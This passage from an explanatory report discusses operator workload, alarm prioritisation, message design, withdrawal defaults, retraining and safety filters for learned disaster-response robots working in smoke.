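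Three such robots would be much harder to supervise. At the same rates, the learned policy would raise about 32 requests in 10 minutes. If each took 11 seconds and the operator handled one at a time, they would fill 59 percent of the session. The fixed rule's 51 alerts would take almost 12 minutes, longer than the session. These figures are somewhat too high, because the operator may be free before the robot has fully recovered, but the operator would still have little time for anything else.

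When alarms coincide, helping the robot that needs the least time first shortens the total wait. Suppose A needs four minutes of help and B needs one. If A is helped first, the two robots wait a total of nine minutes (four for A and five for B). If B is helped first, they wait six. A robot near a drop or a drone low on charge should still go first. If smoke triggers all three alarms, the display should show a single warning that lists A, B and C.

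A bare "uncertainty 0.83" gives the operator little to act on. A message such as "Robot A is slipping on wet debris and has stopped. Robot B is waiting behind it. Reverse A or continue? Decide within two minutes" would be more useful. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested a disaster-response display that showed high-level evaluations of the robot's surroundings. The display lowered operators' perceived workload, helped them change the robot's level of autonomy faster, and increased their trust in their understanding of the situation.

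Adding operators spreads the work but requires coordination. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) found that workload rose and trust fell when operators no longer worked side by side. But higher trust is not always better. Dimša and colleagues cite evacuation experiments in which people followed a robot even after seeing it behave unreliably.

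### Withdraw or retrain

A robot should decide to withdraw while it still can. If a drone has six minutes of charge and needs four to fly back, it can hover for at most two minutes while waiting for an answer, and less if it keeps a reserve. A ground robot can wait longer, but the aftershock may have blocked the route it came in by. Each robot therefore needs a default action for when no answer arrives, such as returning to the last place where it had a radio signal.

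Retraining can fix the underlying problem, but not during a 20-minute mission. Engineers first have to reproduce the new conditions in the simulator, and after retraining they need new missions in familiar conditions to reset the alarm threshold. They should also test the new policy in clear air, because training on smoke can make it worse there. Recordings from just before and after each alarm are useful for this work even if the robot handled the situation well.

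### Are uncertainty scores necessary?

Engineers could try to do without uncertainty scores. A policy trained in smoke may keep working when smoke arrives, with no alarm for an operator to handle. A safety filter, such as the check in PA-SaR, stops dangerous moves even when the policy gives a wrong action high probability, an error that action entropy misses. It also needs no uncertainty threshold. Based on the evidence from PA-SaR, a team that can use only one safeguard should probably choose the filter.

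But robust training covers the changes that its designers put into the simulator, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that robustness to one kind of disturbance is a poor predictor of robustness to another. Filters have a similar limit. Munoz filters the commands of drones in wildfire smoke with control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that keep a system within limits its designers defined. Such a filter can enforce a minimum distance between drones, but it cannot protect them from a hazard that nobody described. Maguire and colleagues make the same objection to penalties and safe regions that designers fix in advance.

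A filter also depends on what the robot senses. When Dimša and colleagues added errors to the readings of ground stability, the planner with the adaptive margin still avoided all obstacles and survivors at moderate error levels. At the highest level, it hit an obstacle or a survivor in 9 of 250 runs. In smoke, a filter that relies on cells wrongly marked clear on B's map would approve a move into fresh rubble, while a separate check on the sensor readings might still raise an alarm. If the smoky readings are identical to those from an empty corridor, both safeguards fail, and B has to be driving slowly enough to survive hitting the rubble.
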